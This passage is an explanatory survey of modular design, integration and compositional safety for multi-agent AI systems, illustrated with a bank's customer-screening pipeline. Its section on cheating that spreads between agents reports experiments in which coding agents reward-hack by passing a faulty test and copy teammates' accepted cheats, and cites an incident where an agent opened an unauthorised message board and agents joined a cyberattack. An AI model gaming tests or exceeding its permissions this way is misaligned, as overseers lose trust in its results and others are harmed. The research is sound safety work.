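Some firms used partial mirroring, dividing the work along module boundaries but keeping people who understood more than their own firm's part. This strategy did well in all 20 studies where it appeared. Colfer and Baldwin suspect that this is because management scholars tend to study successful firms, so the record doesn't show how often the strategy fails.

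Open collaborative projects, most of which produce software, are the main exception to mirroring. In one project, developers in different parts of the world contributed to the same module on the same day. In some programming contests, competitors could read and copy one another's entries, and dozens of people contributed to the winning entry.

These contributors often don't need to talk because they can see in the code what others have done. They inspect it, make a change and check the result, and if the change does damage, somebody restores the earlier version. This works for small changes with few effects elsewhere. But most large programs also have a tangled core, and in many open projects a small group of regular contributors looks after the most complex parts and communicates constantly.

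Gosme (2025), in *Causal symmetrization as an empirical signature of operational autonomy in complex systems*, looked for signs that a project's code influences its developers' work in 50 large open-source projects. In young projects, developer activity predicted later changes in the code's structure better than the reverse. In mature ones, each predicted the other about equally well. But the pattern weakened or reversed when Gosme changed the cutoff between young and mature projects, so it is weak evidence of such influence.

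### Why integrators need to know more than they make

Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, studied the control systems of aircraft engines. They concluded that a firm that combines several technologies has to know more than it needs for the parts it makes itself, because parts can affect one another in ways nobody predicted and because technologies develop at different speeds. If electronic controls improve much faster than the engine's mechanical parts, for example, somebody has to judge when a new control unit requires changes elsewhere.

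Brusoni and Prencipe (2001) call a firm that coordinates suppliers in this way a "systems integrator." They argue that a modular design isn't enough, because somebody still has to actively manage the suppliers and their work. Colfer and Baldwin cite a later study by the same two researchers of what can happen without that management. Firms that relied on working relationships from an earlier design missed flaws in a new one, and airlines had to ground two fleets of aircraft.

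The bank is a small-scale systems integrator. It needs someone who knows how language models spell foreign names and how screening tools calculate their scores, even though it builds neither the models nor the tools.

### Why modular programmes in the car industry fell short

In the 1990s and early 2000s, Ford and several other car makers tried to have suppliers design and test whole modules, hoping to lower labour costs and speed up innovation. The results were disappointing. MacDuffie (2013), in *Modularity-as-Property, Modularization-as-Process, and ‘Modularity’-as-Frame*, attributes much of this to an analogy between cars and personal computers. MacDuffie thinks computers are unusually modular and that most products mix modular and integral features.

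Car makers also defined their modules by what was convenient in the factory. A dashboard, for example, can arrive at the assembly line as one piece that contains instruments, air vents and wiring. It is a single module for the workers who install it, but the engineers who design the heating and electronics still depend on decisions about other parts of the car.

MacDuffie compares Ford's modularity programme with Hyundai's. Ford tried to modularise quickly by fixing the boundaries between modules, which made it harder for engineers to learn about the dependencies that crossed them. Hyundai concentrated on finding and resolving those dependencies, and worked so closely with its suppliers that they were almost part of the same firm. Hyundai moved more slowly, but its designs kept improving. MacDuffie chose the two companies for the contrast, and they probably differed in other ways that affected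 the results.

### Ways to coordinate across boundaries

Fixed rules, such as the bank's standard customer record, need the least communication and work well for dependencies that people already understand. Chrysler once gave a supplier written specifications for the Jeep Cherokee's windscreen wipers, but the supplier misunderstood some of them. The design failed, and the two firms had to start again.

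On the second attempt, Chrysler's and the supplier's engineers met in person and phoned each other every day. This is mutual adjustment, in which people on both sides of a boundary keep changing their work in response to each other. It suits new and closely linked components. Colfer and Baldwin found that it succeeded between firms that shared a goal neither could reach alone and expected to keep working together. Toyota, Honda and Nissan, for instance, taught their own methods to their suppliers and agreed with them on clear rules for sharing the gains.

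Mutual adjustment can also pay off when the interfaces stay the same. In *Breaking Mirror for the Customers*, Leo studied 173 firms that build computer systems on Intel's x86 standard, for which ready-made components are easy to buy. Firms whose customers demanded high performance or reliability were more likely to depart from the ready-made components. Leo takes this as a sign that these firms are more closely integrated, as they need to be to adjust the settings of several components together. But the choice of components is an indirect measure of how people work together.

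A central integrator reviews proposals from all the teams and decides for the whole system. Simulations by Rivkin and Siggelkow, which Chang and Harrington describe in the handbook chapter *Agent-Based Models of Organizations*, suggest that this helps most when the teams' decisions are moderately interdependent. If the decisions are independent, the review only causes delay. If nearly every decision affects the others, an integrator who accepts only improvements soon gets stuck with a mediocre design. Sending the integrator more proposals helped, but making the integrator more skilled didn't.

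Economists have also studied what headquarters can learn from self-interested managers. In the model in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008), division managers tell each other more of the truth as coordination becomes more important, but they tell headquarters less. Leaving decisions to the divisions can then work better even when coordination matters a great deal. But *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015) shows that a centralised organisation can adapt better to local conditions even if local managers know more about them and have almost no conflicting interests.

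Siggelkow and Levinthal (2003), in *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*, simulated firms whose departments first search separately for improvements and later search together. In an invented example of why this can work, departments A and B each choose between an old and a new method, and each department's score depends on both departments' choices.

| A's method | B's method | A's score | B's score | Total |
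| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| New | Old | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| New | New | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Old | New | 6 | 1 | 7 |

If both departments start with their old methods, a central manager who tries one change at a time will keep them, because either change alone lowers the firm's total. If the departments instead take turns choosing their own methods, they never settle. Department A switches to its new method to gain a point, Department B switches to recover its losses, A switches back, and then B does too. The total averages 9.25, which is worse than if neither had changed. But if a central manager takes over after A's first switch and chooses the better of the two possible changes, the total reaches 12 and stays there.

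Siggelkow and Levinthal simulated firms with six decisions, divided equally between two departments. Their central and divided firms searched much like the undivided and divided firms, respectively, in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation of different numbers of modules. Chang and Harrington explain that a third type of firm was divided at first, typically for 25 periods, and then became central. Siggelkow and Levinthal averaged their results over 10,000 randomly generated problems.

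When no dependencies crossed departments, a divided firm improved faster than a central one, but the two did equally well in the long run. When the value of each decision depended on two others, a firm that divided temporarily did worse than the central firm at first but did best in the long run.

Centralized firms recovered better from small changes in their environment, and temporarily divided firms recovered better from large ones. A bank that only needs to adjust its threshold should do so centrally. If it is redesigning the whole customer check, it could let two teams develop rival approaches for a few months before one person combines them. The teams can work safely on old files, since searching separately is likely to make results worse at first.

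### Who may send work back in a team of AI agents

Many AI systems put one agent in charge of the others, but studies disagree on whether these teams do better than flat ones. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, cite one study in which flat teams did better on four tests of common sense and social reasoning, and another in which layered teams did better at reading comprehension. Both studies compared whole systems that also differed in their instructions, roles and tools.

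Agachan and colleagues compared two teams of AI agents, trying to vary only the manager's authority. Each team wrote one business report on each of 43 gaming laptops, using the laptop's specifications and customer reviews. In both teams, a Researcher found the facts, an Analyst looked for patterns, a Writer wrote the report, a Critic checked it, and a Manager directed the work. The hierarchical team's Manager could order an agent to redo its work, up to twice per report, while the flat team's Manager could only comment. The worker roles used the same models in both teams. Five language models then scored the reports from 1 to 5.

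| Measure | Flat team | Hierarchical team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usefulness of the report | 4.72 | 4.62 |
| Hedging words, such as "may" and "could", per 1,000 words | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Tokens per report | 49,370 | 74,781 |

The flat teams' reports also scored slightly higher for clarity, but that result depended on which models judged them. Nearly all the reports from both kinds of team stated the laptops' specifications correctly.

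The quality gap seems to have come from the revisions. The hierarchical team's first drafts had no more hedging words than the flat team's reports. When the Manager asked for a revision, the Writer typically kept 88 per cent of the draft and added qualifications. In the 11 cases where the Manager never sent anything back, the hierarchical team's reports were no worse than the flat team's. Each round of revision was associated with a 0.14-point drop in clarity, although the Manager may have sent back the weaker drafts more often.

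The difference in usefulness was only a tenth of a point, and people may not notice it. When two human readers compared the reports on 20 laptops, one preferred the flat team's in 14 of 20 cases and the other in seven of 19. Some of the extra hedging may have been justified, since customer reviews rarely prove anything. The teams also differed in more than authority, because the hierarchical Manager read everything its team had written, while the flat team's Manager read only the latest contribution.

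Agachan and colleagues recommend that a manager agent be allowed to send work back only for problems it can verify, such as a missing section or a false specification. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it because there were almost no factual errors to catch. They suggest a follow-up that compares revisions prompted by a failed check with revisions prompted only by the manager's opinion.

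### Do the findings about people apply to agents?

The experiment partly contradicts a theory about human teams by Kocak, Levinthal and Puranam. They expected flat teams to agree on vague, averaged positions, and teams with a leader to reach clear ones quickly but risk settling too early. In the experiment, the agents with a manager were vaguer. Their reports also had less strategic depth, which does fit the risk of settling too early. The theory assumes that workers change their minds when a superior corrects them, but the Writer seems to have softened its wording without reconsidering the analysis.

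The explanation for mirroring only partly applies to agents. People mirror because talking takes time and nobody can keep track of everything. Agents also use tokens to communicate and can read only a limited amount at once. But an operator can add an agent or redirect its messages in minutes, while GCA would have had to reorganise whole departments. Agents that read and add to a shared record work somewhat like contributors to an open-source project, so they may not need direct contact for small changes.

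An agent's instructions could nonetheless have the same effect as Kasper's assessment criteria. An agent instructed to judge a new screening tool by the old list of features may well overlook an improvement in how the tool works with the customer record. The person who maintains the list therefore has to understand both the screening tool and the customer record.

### An interface change at the bank

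Suppose the bank's reviewer notices that "not found" in the customer record covers two cases. Sometimes the papers don't contain a director's date of birth, and the bank has to ask the customer. At other times the document search missed the right page, and the bank only has to search again. The reviewer suggests replacing "not found" with "not stated" and "page missing".

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, discuss a similar change. An online shop's software marks an order as "cancelled" whether the customer cancelled it or the payment took too long, and the shop wants a separate status, "expired", for late payments. AI agents can change the code quickly, but they can't settle what should happen when a payment arrives after the order expires, or how old software should handle a status it doesn't recognize. Two agents working from different drafts may also make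 changes that are each correct but conflict with each other.

Anyone, including a supplier or an agent, should be able to propose a change to the record. Kasper's engineers missed the importance of the gap because they judged the machine by their experience with contact aligners, so suggestions from people who see several parts at once, like the reviewer, are especially valuable. One employee, the integrator, should then write the new version and list every part that reads it. Agents may draft the changes to the instructions and code, but only from that version.

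Suppose the screening tool, the deciding component and the payments department's own screening all read the record. The people in charge of each part test it with the new entries. The integrator then tests the whole check, including the case of a sanctioned director whose papers give no date of birth. An old screening tool that recognizes only "not found" might treat "not stated" as conflicting with the date on the sanctions list and lower the score of a real match. If an agent makes a mistake in these tests, the integrator should send its work back with the failed case attached.

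Wang and Liu also ask who may accept the risk that remains after testing. In some organisations one person can decide for everyone, and in others several people must agree. The bank is probably in the second group, since the head of payments can't accept a risk to the customer check on behalf of the head of compliance. Nobody has yet tested their theory, but it is useful to decide before the tests begin who can accept the risk.

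The old and new versions of the record then have to coexist for a while. One part writes the record and three read it, and each can be on the old or the new version, so there are 16 possible combinations. If the bank updates the readers one at a time in a fixed order and the writer last, the system passes through only five of them.

| Stage | What the bank does | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
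| 1 | Adds a version number to every record | A reader rejects the extra field |
| 2 | Updates the readers one at a time so that they accept both versions | A supplier can't update its tool in time |
| 3 | Changes the model's instructions so that it writes the new entries | The model still writes "not found" now and then |
| 4 | Removes the old version | A rarely used program still needs it |

If the screening supplier is late, the bank can add a short program that changes both new entries back to "not found" before they reach the old tool. The tool then works as before, but doesn't benefit from the distinction between the two entries.

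No program can convert the old records in the other direction, because "not found" could mean either of the two cases. The bank should mark those entries "reason unknown" and have someone reread the papers, starting with directors whose names resemble an entry on a sanctions list. It should also keep the old version available for at least a year, in case the payments department runs a yearly job that depends on it.

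## Checking the assembled system

Before a new version of the customer record goes live, the bank's integrator tests the whole check, and somebody has to repeat the tests after every change. Approving each part once would save time, but it may not show that the whole system is safe. The paired swap tests on simulated robots suggest that a part's own score is a poor guide to how well the whole will work. There is also a mathematical objection to inferring that a system is safe from the safety of its parts.

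### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, March 2026) describes an agent by its capabilities, such as querying a database or booking a flight. Rules define which capabilities, held together, produce another. In this model, an agent is safe if no chain of rules leads from its capabilities to a forbidden result.

The smallest unsafe combination needs only one rule, which is that capabilities A and B together produce the forbidden result F. One agent has A and another has B. Neither can reach F alone, so both pass inspection, but they can reach it if they pool their capabilities. At the bank, A might be reading customer files, B sending email to outside addresses, and F a customer's data being emailed to a stranger.

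Designers often map dependencies as arrows between pairs of items. Here an arrow from A to F means that A alone is enough to reach F. The table compares the real situation with every way of drawing the arrows.

| Arrows to F | Agent with A | Agent with B | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real situation | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| None | Safe | Safe | Safe (wrong) |
| From A | Unsafe (wrong) | Safe | Unsafe |
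| From B | Safe | Unsafe (wrong) | Unsafe |
| From A and from B | Unsafe (wrong) | Unsafe (wrong) | Unsafe |

Arrows between A and B don't help, because every path on the map starts from a single capability, so the map can only show two agents reaching together what one of them could reach alone. A designer can fix this by adding a box for "A and B", but only after noticing that the combination matters. The bank's design structure matrix has the same weakness, since two marks in a row don't show whether a part needs both of two others or either one.

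Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon was already known. Logicians had described it in older formal systems, and security specialists have studied for decades how attackers combine individually harmless permissions. For the same reason, many firms don't let the employee who registers a supplier also approve its invoices.

Spera also turns the theorem into a checking method. The designer lists the smallest unsafe combinations of capabilities, and a group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of them. Software can check this quickly whenever an agent joins the group.

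The method works only if the list of rules is complete. If nobody has noticed that A and B produce F, the software approves the pair. The list of unsafe combinations can also become very long. If a leak takes ten steps and the agents can use either of two tools for each, there are 1,024 minimal unsafe combinations. The method treats a capability as either present or absent, so it can't assess an agent that must be able to send email but misuses that ability once in a thousand cases.

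Two of Spera's other theorems are wrong, although the main one doesn't depend on them. The first is that each added capability brings diminishing returns, but in the smallest case, A and B each add one capability alone and three together. The second is that it is computationally hard to tell whether a given combination is a smallest unsafe one. A program can do this easily by working out what the combination reaches, then repeating the calculation with each member left out in turn.

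Spera found joint dependencies in 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded sequences of tool calls from two public collections. In a joint dependency, one step needs several earlier results at once, as when an assistant can book a flight only after it has compared prices and checked visa rules. Diagrams that link steps only in pairs therefore misdescribe many real tasks, but those sequences weren't unsafe. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in the larger collection, and two people checked a tenth of them. Spera planned to analyse two more collections but had no results from them yet. Spera's company, Minerva CQ, has a patent pending on the method and so has a commercial interest in the result.

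### Agents that wait for a message

A message from one agent can also make another agent dangerous. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, imagine "senders", which only send a number, and "receivers", which respond only to a particular number. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it receives the number 1, receiver 2 does so if it receives the number 2, and otherwise they do nothing. Each agent is harmless alone, whatever its input.

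Suppose a regulator wants a list of approved agents such that a pair is safe exactly when both members are on it. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both belong on the list. Sender 2 and receiver 1 are also safe together, so they belong on it too. But then sender 1 and receiver 1 are both on the list, and together they run the dangerous program. A stricter list, such as one that bans all receivers, could avoid this but would also rule out safe pairs.

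Testing every possible state of the assembled system would in principle show whether it is safe, because real agents have limited memory, but there are too many states to test. If each of five agents can be in 10,000 states, the system can be in up to 10²⁰. Franco and Gershenson prove that deciding whether an assembled system is safe is extremely hard in general, even when each agent is simple enough to check completely. These are worst-case results about agents built for the proof, so they don't show how often ordinary agents are dangerous together.

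### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Interface contracts can allow approvals of individual parts to support a conclusion about the whole system. In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer shows that each component keeps its guarantee whenever its assumption holds, and that the other components' guarantees make that assumption true. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that guarantees to issue refunds only within the authorised limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. If the service guarantees valid authorisations, the engineer can conclude that the two together keep refunds within the limit without examining all their joint states.

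For the bank, the argument has four links.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Document search | The collection holds every ownership filing | The model receives every filing |
| Language model | It receives every filing | The record lists every large owner |
| Screening tool | The record lists every large owner | Each owner has a screening result |
| Deciding component | Each owner has a screening result | It never recommends a customer with an unresolved match |

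If all four links hold and the collection is complete, the bank never receives a recommendation to accept a company while a match on one of the company's large owners is unresolved. The same reasoning shows the problem with sender 1 and receiver 1. Receiver 1 is safe only if the number 1 never arrives, and sender 1 violates that condition.

The argument becomes harder when components depend on each other in a loop. Saying that the search is right because the model is right, and the model is right because the search is right, proves nothing. Engineers can avoid this circularity by arguing in steps, so that each component relies only on what the others have done so far. If the search and the model both start correctly, and each stays correct for one more step as long as the other has been correct up to then, neither can be the first to fail.

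### Why the reasoning is weaker for language models

Nobody can guarantee that a language model will always list every owner. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, therefore propose guarantees that hold with a stated probability. If *n* guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*, then

the probability that all of them hold ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ* − (*n* − 1).

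If each of the bank's four links holds in 99 per cent of files, the whole chain holds in at least 96 per cent, regardless of how the failures are related. With ten such links, the minimum falls to 90 per cent.

The probabilities have to come from tests, and the usual statistics assume that the trials are independent. An agent's steps aren't independent, because each depends on the text before it. Bensalem and colleagues add that when a supplier replaces the model, the contracts can stay the same but somebody has to measure every probability again.

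An ordinary contract also guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. If the record omits a single middle name, the screening tool's guarantee lapses, even for the other owners. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer a guarantee that weakens in proportion to the breach. That requires a way to measure how much two texts differ in meaning, which nobody has for the open-ended text that language models handle. Two summaries may differ by one word yet disagree about who owns the company.

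Messages from other agents can also mislead an agent, even when they contain no forbidden instruction. A check that a human authorised the original instruction doesn't cover these messages. In a position paper without experiments, Bensalem and colleagues suggest a further check that traces each instruction back to a human. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, found no general method for verifying arbitrary systems of several agents from their parts.

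### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Formal methods cover only the interactions that somebody has written down. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the others. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators thought the valve was shut. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

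Perrow attributed such accidents to two properties of a system. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways its operators don't expect or can't see at the time. It is tightly coupled if one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack and few chances to stop or improvise.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple interactions | Most assembly-line manufacturing | Dams |
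| Complex interactions | Universities | Nuclear power plants |

Perrow argued that complex, tightly coupled systems will sooner or later have an accident caused by several small failures combining, however careful the staff are. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more interactions. Researchers at Berkeley later objected that some organisations, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers, run such systems with very few accidents. It is also hard to measure complexity and coupling without being influenced by which systems have already failed.

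Modular design is supposed to reduce both properties. Clear boundaries leave fewer ways for a fault in one module to reach another, and buffers between modules give people time to respond. The bank's boundaries have only partly worked, since a new model's spelling of a surname can still change a screening score. The bank has more control over response time. As long as a human signs each decision, a suspicious file can wait for days. If the deciding component opened accounts by itself within seconds, the spelling problem could let in several sanctioned customers before anyone noticed a pattern. A compulsory waiting period would loosen the coupling, but the spelling could still change the score.

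### Parts that share one model

Module boundaries don't isolate a fault in something all the modules share. The backup unit on Ariane 5 was no help because it ran the same software as the active unit. The bank would take a similar risk if it used the same language model to write the summary and check it for missing owners.

How much this matters depends on whether the bank needs both components to work or only one. Suppose each fails on 2 per cent of files.

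| How the failures are related | Files that fail if both must work | Files that fail if one is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 3.96% | 0.04% |
| Half of each component's failures shared | 3% | 1% |
| Always on the same files | 2% | 2% |

Shared failures help a little in a chain, because the faults fall on fewer files, but they can make a backup useless. A checker that seems to reduce missed owners from one file in 50 to one in 2,500 makes no difference if it misses the same owners as the component it checks.

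Bensalem and colleagues recommend using different models, but they expect some shared failures to remain because leading models are trained on much of the same data and all the checks read the same plan. The bank can measure the overlap by taking test files on which the first model missed an owner and counting how often the second misses the same one. If the second model misses 2 per cent of owners overall but 40 per cent of those the first model missed, it is a weak backup. A check that doesn't use a language model, such as adding up the owners' shares, is more likely to fail on different files.

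### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also influence one another just by reading one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agent sessions. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. It was told not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

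The table gives results from four of the experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always as "rejected" | 34% |

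Someone who tested this model alone would have concluded that it usually obeyed the rule. The agents couldn't alter one another's files, and their only link was text they were free to ignore. In Simon's terms, the link was weak but far from negligible.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each, one planted agent cheated in every round, and each of the other agents could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. A test that stopped after one round would have missed most of the effect. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating on the first problem reached only 12 per cent.

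Warnings were much less effective when the record labelled a cheat as accepted. In a separate experiment, 82 per cent of agents cheated after a warning about an accepted cheat, compared with 20 per cent after the same warning about an unlabelled one. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that a cheat isn't accepted just because it passes a faulty visible test.

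After seeing a cheat accepted, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated again on a new problem in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. Short handoffs therefore limited the spread of cheating, but they also lost facts in Fiducia-bench.

These results depend heavily on the model and the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 networked agents working on a second problem cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating could also start without a planted example. When agents worked alone and read a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests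 would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence.

Franco and Gershenson cite a hacking incident outside the laboratory in which one agent opened an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and roughly 90 per cent of those active on the board joined a cyberattack. The bank's agents read old case files, so they might copy a summary that skipped a hard ownership question and was still approved. Nobody seems to have tested this for document checks, but the bank could do so by planting such a summary in the old files.

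### What aviation regulators approve once

Aircraft makers have faced the question of whether approvals can be reused for decades. Traditionally, each function on an aircraft, such as the autopilot, had its own computer, which was expensive but isolated faults. In integrated modular avionics, several functions share computers and networks, so regulators need evidence that a fault in one function can't disturb another.

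Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, explained why ordinary interfaces aren't enough for this purpose. Concorde's tyres had normal interfaces with the runway and the wheel bay, and an engineer could check the tyres' strength and heat against those. But a disintegrating tyre could also throw debris into the fuel tanks in the wing. No interface covered that danger, and it might not exist on an aircraft with a different layout, so an inspector could find it only by examining the tyres as installed on the aircraft.

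Rushby concluded that fully general modular approval is impossible, but that a narrower kind can work for software. It requires partitioning, where the shared computer itself stops a faulty program from taking another's memory, processing time or communications, because a faulty program may not follow the limits on its own. Each program also needs weaker guarantees for when something has gone wrong, arranged in numbered levels, with level zero for normal operation.

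The levels prevent a domino effect, in which one program's fault could push a second to level 1, the second's weaker output could push the first to level 2, and so on. To prevent this, a program must deliver at least its level-1 guarantee whenever its own faults are no worse than level 1 and its neighbours deliver their level-1 guarantees or better. The screening tool's contract already has two levels, since the tool returns an error when it can't search a list. If the deciding component receives that error, or gets no reply within a time limit, it should send the file to the reviewer as unscreened and refuse to open the account. Rushby warns that components that wait for one another's replies are more tightly coupled and fail in more complicated ways.

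European regulators now divide the work in a similar way. *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lets a manufacturer build up evidence in stages.

| Item | Evidence the manufacturer can reuse | What it must check on assembly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared computer | Its services, its partitioning and an exhaustive list of conditions for its use | That the settings and installation meet those conditions, and that unused functions can't interfere |
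| Each program | Its own behaviour and its use of shared resources | That all the programs together stay within the computer's limits |
| Aircraft | Parts of the evidence from earlier projects, where they still apply | The complete aircraft, including faults that affect several functions |

The gain comes from what EASA calls composability. If adding a program can't invalidate what the manufacturer has already verified about the others, the manufacturer doesn't have to retest every old program on the complete system. However, a formal authorisation for the shared computer doesn't by itself show that the computer suits a particular aircraft. EASA also lists faults common to several identical modules as a concern, as does a draft of the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Integrated Modular Avionics (IMA)*.

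Only part of this approach carries over to language models. The bank can partition their permissions, memory and network access. But a faulty program in a partition can still harm others, though only by doing its job badly or sending them wrong data. Flight programs mostly exchange numbers with known ranges, whereas agents exchange open-ended text, which was enough to spread cheating among Vaid's agents. A supplier also cannot list every condition under which a language model will perform as tested.

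### Modular safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a modular safety case, engineers write a separate argument for each part of the system, listing its claims, the evidence for them and the claims it relies on from other arguments. They use these dependencies to find which arguments a change affects, and leave the rest alone.

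*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the idea to mathematical proofs about AI agents. If a payment provider changes its access rules, an engineer can follow the links from that condition to every proof that relies on it. Reusing proofs saves work, but someone still has to check that the modules are compatible in each new combination. The links are also limited by what the engineers know. Rushby's *Compositional Assurance* requires evidence that nobody has overlooked an interface, including interactions through shared resources and the physical equipment the software controls.

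A modular safety case for the bank might divide the evidence as follows.

| Item | What the bank can approve once | What it must recheck when it connects or changes parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name-conversion program | It follows the agreed spelling standard | Names reach it in the original script where the papers show it |
| Screening tool | It returns a result or an error for every name in a standard test | The threshold suits the names that the present model writes |
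| Permissions | Each component can use only its own tools | Connected components don't together hold a forbidden combination |
| Language model | It accepts the required file formats and lengths | Its summaries are complete on the bank's own files, with the present instructions |
| Second model that checks summaries | It finds a known share of planted omissions | It doesn't miss the same owners as the first model |

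The approvals in the middle column are valid only until the component changes. For the right-hand column, the bank also has to test the whole system with a fault in it. It can disconnect the screening tool, remove an ownership filing from the collection, or put a badly written but approved summary among the old cases. The system passes the first test if no account opens without screening. It passes the second if a component reports the missing filing or the reviewer receives the file marked as incomplete. The third test needs several rounds of new cases, because a bad example may take time to spread.

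## Assigning responsibility among suppliers and operators

Even careful tests will miss some faults. Suppose the bank opens an account for a shipping company and finds out a year later that a man on a sanctions list owns a third of it. One firm supplied the language model and another the screening tool, the bank's own programmers wrote the deciding component, and the reviewer signed the file. The regulator will want to know which of them should have prevented the error, as will the lawyers who write the contracts between the bank and its suppliers.

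### How engineers see their share

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI systems about how they dealt with the harm those systems might do. The interviewees worked at universities, on open-source projects, and at companies ranging from small start-ups to firms with more than 100,000 employees. They accepted that AI could do harm, but mostly thought preventing it was a job for somebody earlier or later in the chain. Their reasons for thinking so depended on how far they worked from the final user.

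| Distance from the user | What the engineer worked on | Where he placed the responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far | A general method for improving machine-learning models | With whoever applies the method, since he saw no risk beyond those of machine learning in general |
| Middle | Machine-translation demonstrations made from existing parts | With the client who finally deploys a service |
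| Near | Virtual-reality software for defence customers | Partly with his own company, although he was glad that managers dealt with the customers |

Another engineer compared himself to a man who makes pipe-making equipment. He didn't see how he could stop somebody from using it to make gun barrels.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity. They argue that engineers extend information hiding from code to people, and so treat anyone the software might hurt as a detail outside the module. Companies tried to counter this with ethics questionnaires and model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose and known weaknesses. Engineers often treated these as paperwork. One team gave its model card to a contractor, and one engineer said he had no time in his working week for such questions.

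The same people took more responsibility when they stopped thinking as engineers. One watched a client's videos of garment workers who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. The client called the project "object tracking", but she realised that the software would report workers who were only taking a break. Her team kept delaying the project until the client gave up. Another team removed the parts of its toolkit that made it easy to turn a program that finds faces into one that identifies people.

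Widder and Nafus mostly quote their participants rather than count them, and they recruited some through personal contacts, so their study is good evidence of how engineers reason but not of how many reason this way. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still cites it for the claim that modular work spreads responsibility thinly. The best evidence of change since Widder and Nafus's study is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people in the industry. Awareness of responsible AI has grown, and companies do more of this work routinely, but practitioners still lack training, support from their employers and tools that suit their daily tasks. Only two of the studies ran controlled experiments, so the research describes the problem much better than it identifies remedies that work.

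Hopkins and Klyman (2025) argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity that would let people isolate a failure and correct it. This is consistent with the previous finding, despite sounding like the opposite, because engineers can believe in clean boundaries that don't exist. The firm that makes the bank's language model could sincerely regard sanctions screening as someone else's responsibility, even though the model's spelling of surnames changes the screening results.

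Widder and Nafus propose three ways forward and give the drawbacks of each.

| Approach | What it could mean for the bank's model supplier | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work within the modules | Each firm that handles the model adds what it knows to a shared model card | Harms that fit into nobody's module are left to regulators and journalists |
| Strengthen the links | The contract requires a model card, and the bank asks the supplier hard questions and reports problems back | Harmful uses become harder but remain possible |
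| Reject modularity | The supplier builds the check together with the bank's staff and the people it might wrongly refuse | The work is slow and hard to repeat for other customers |

Widder and Nafus illustrate the last approach with a patient intake form for community health workers, which took 19 months of weekly meetings and another six months of biweekly ones. Few banks would pay for that, and stronger links suit a bank that buys parts from several firms. Widder and Nafus did not test any of the three approaches.

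### The accountability boundary

*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) offers a theory of where responsibility for an output ends up. It distinguishes the interface boundary, where users make requests and software routes the work, from the accountability boundary, which surrounds whoever holds the evidence for an output, reviews it, signs off on it and is responsible for it.

AI agents make the interface boundary easy to move. Suppose the bank let a general-purpose agent from an outside company run its customer check. Staff would type their requests into that agent, which would call the document search and the screening tool. The regulator would still hold the bank responsible for every customer it accepted.

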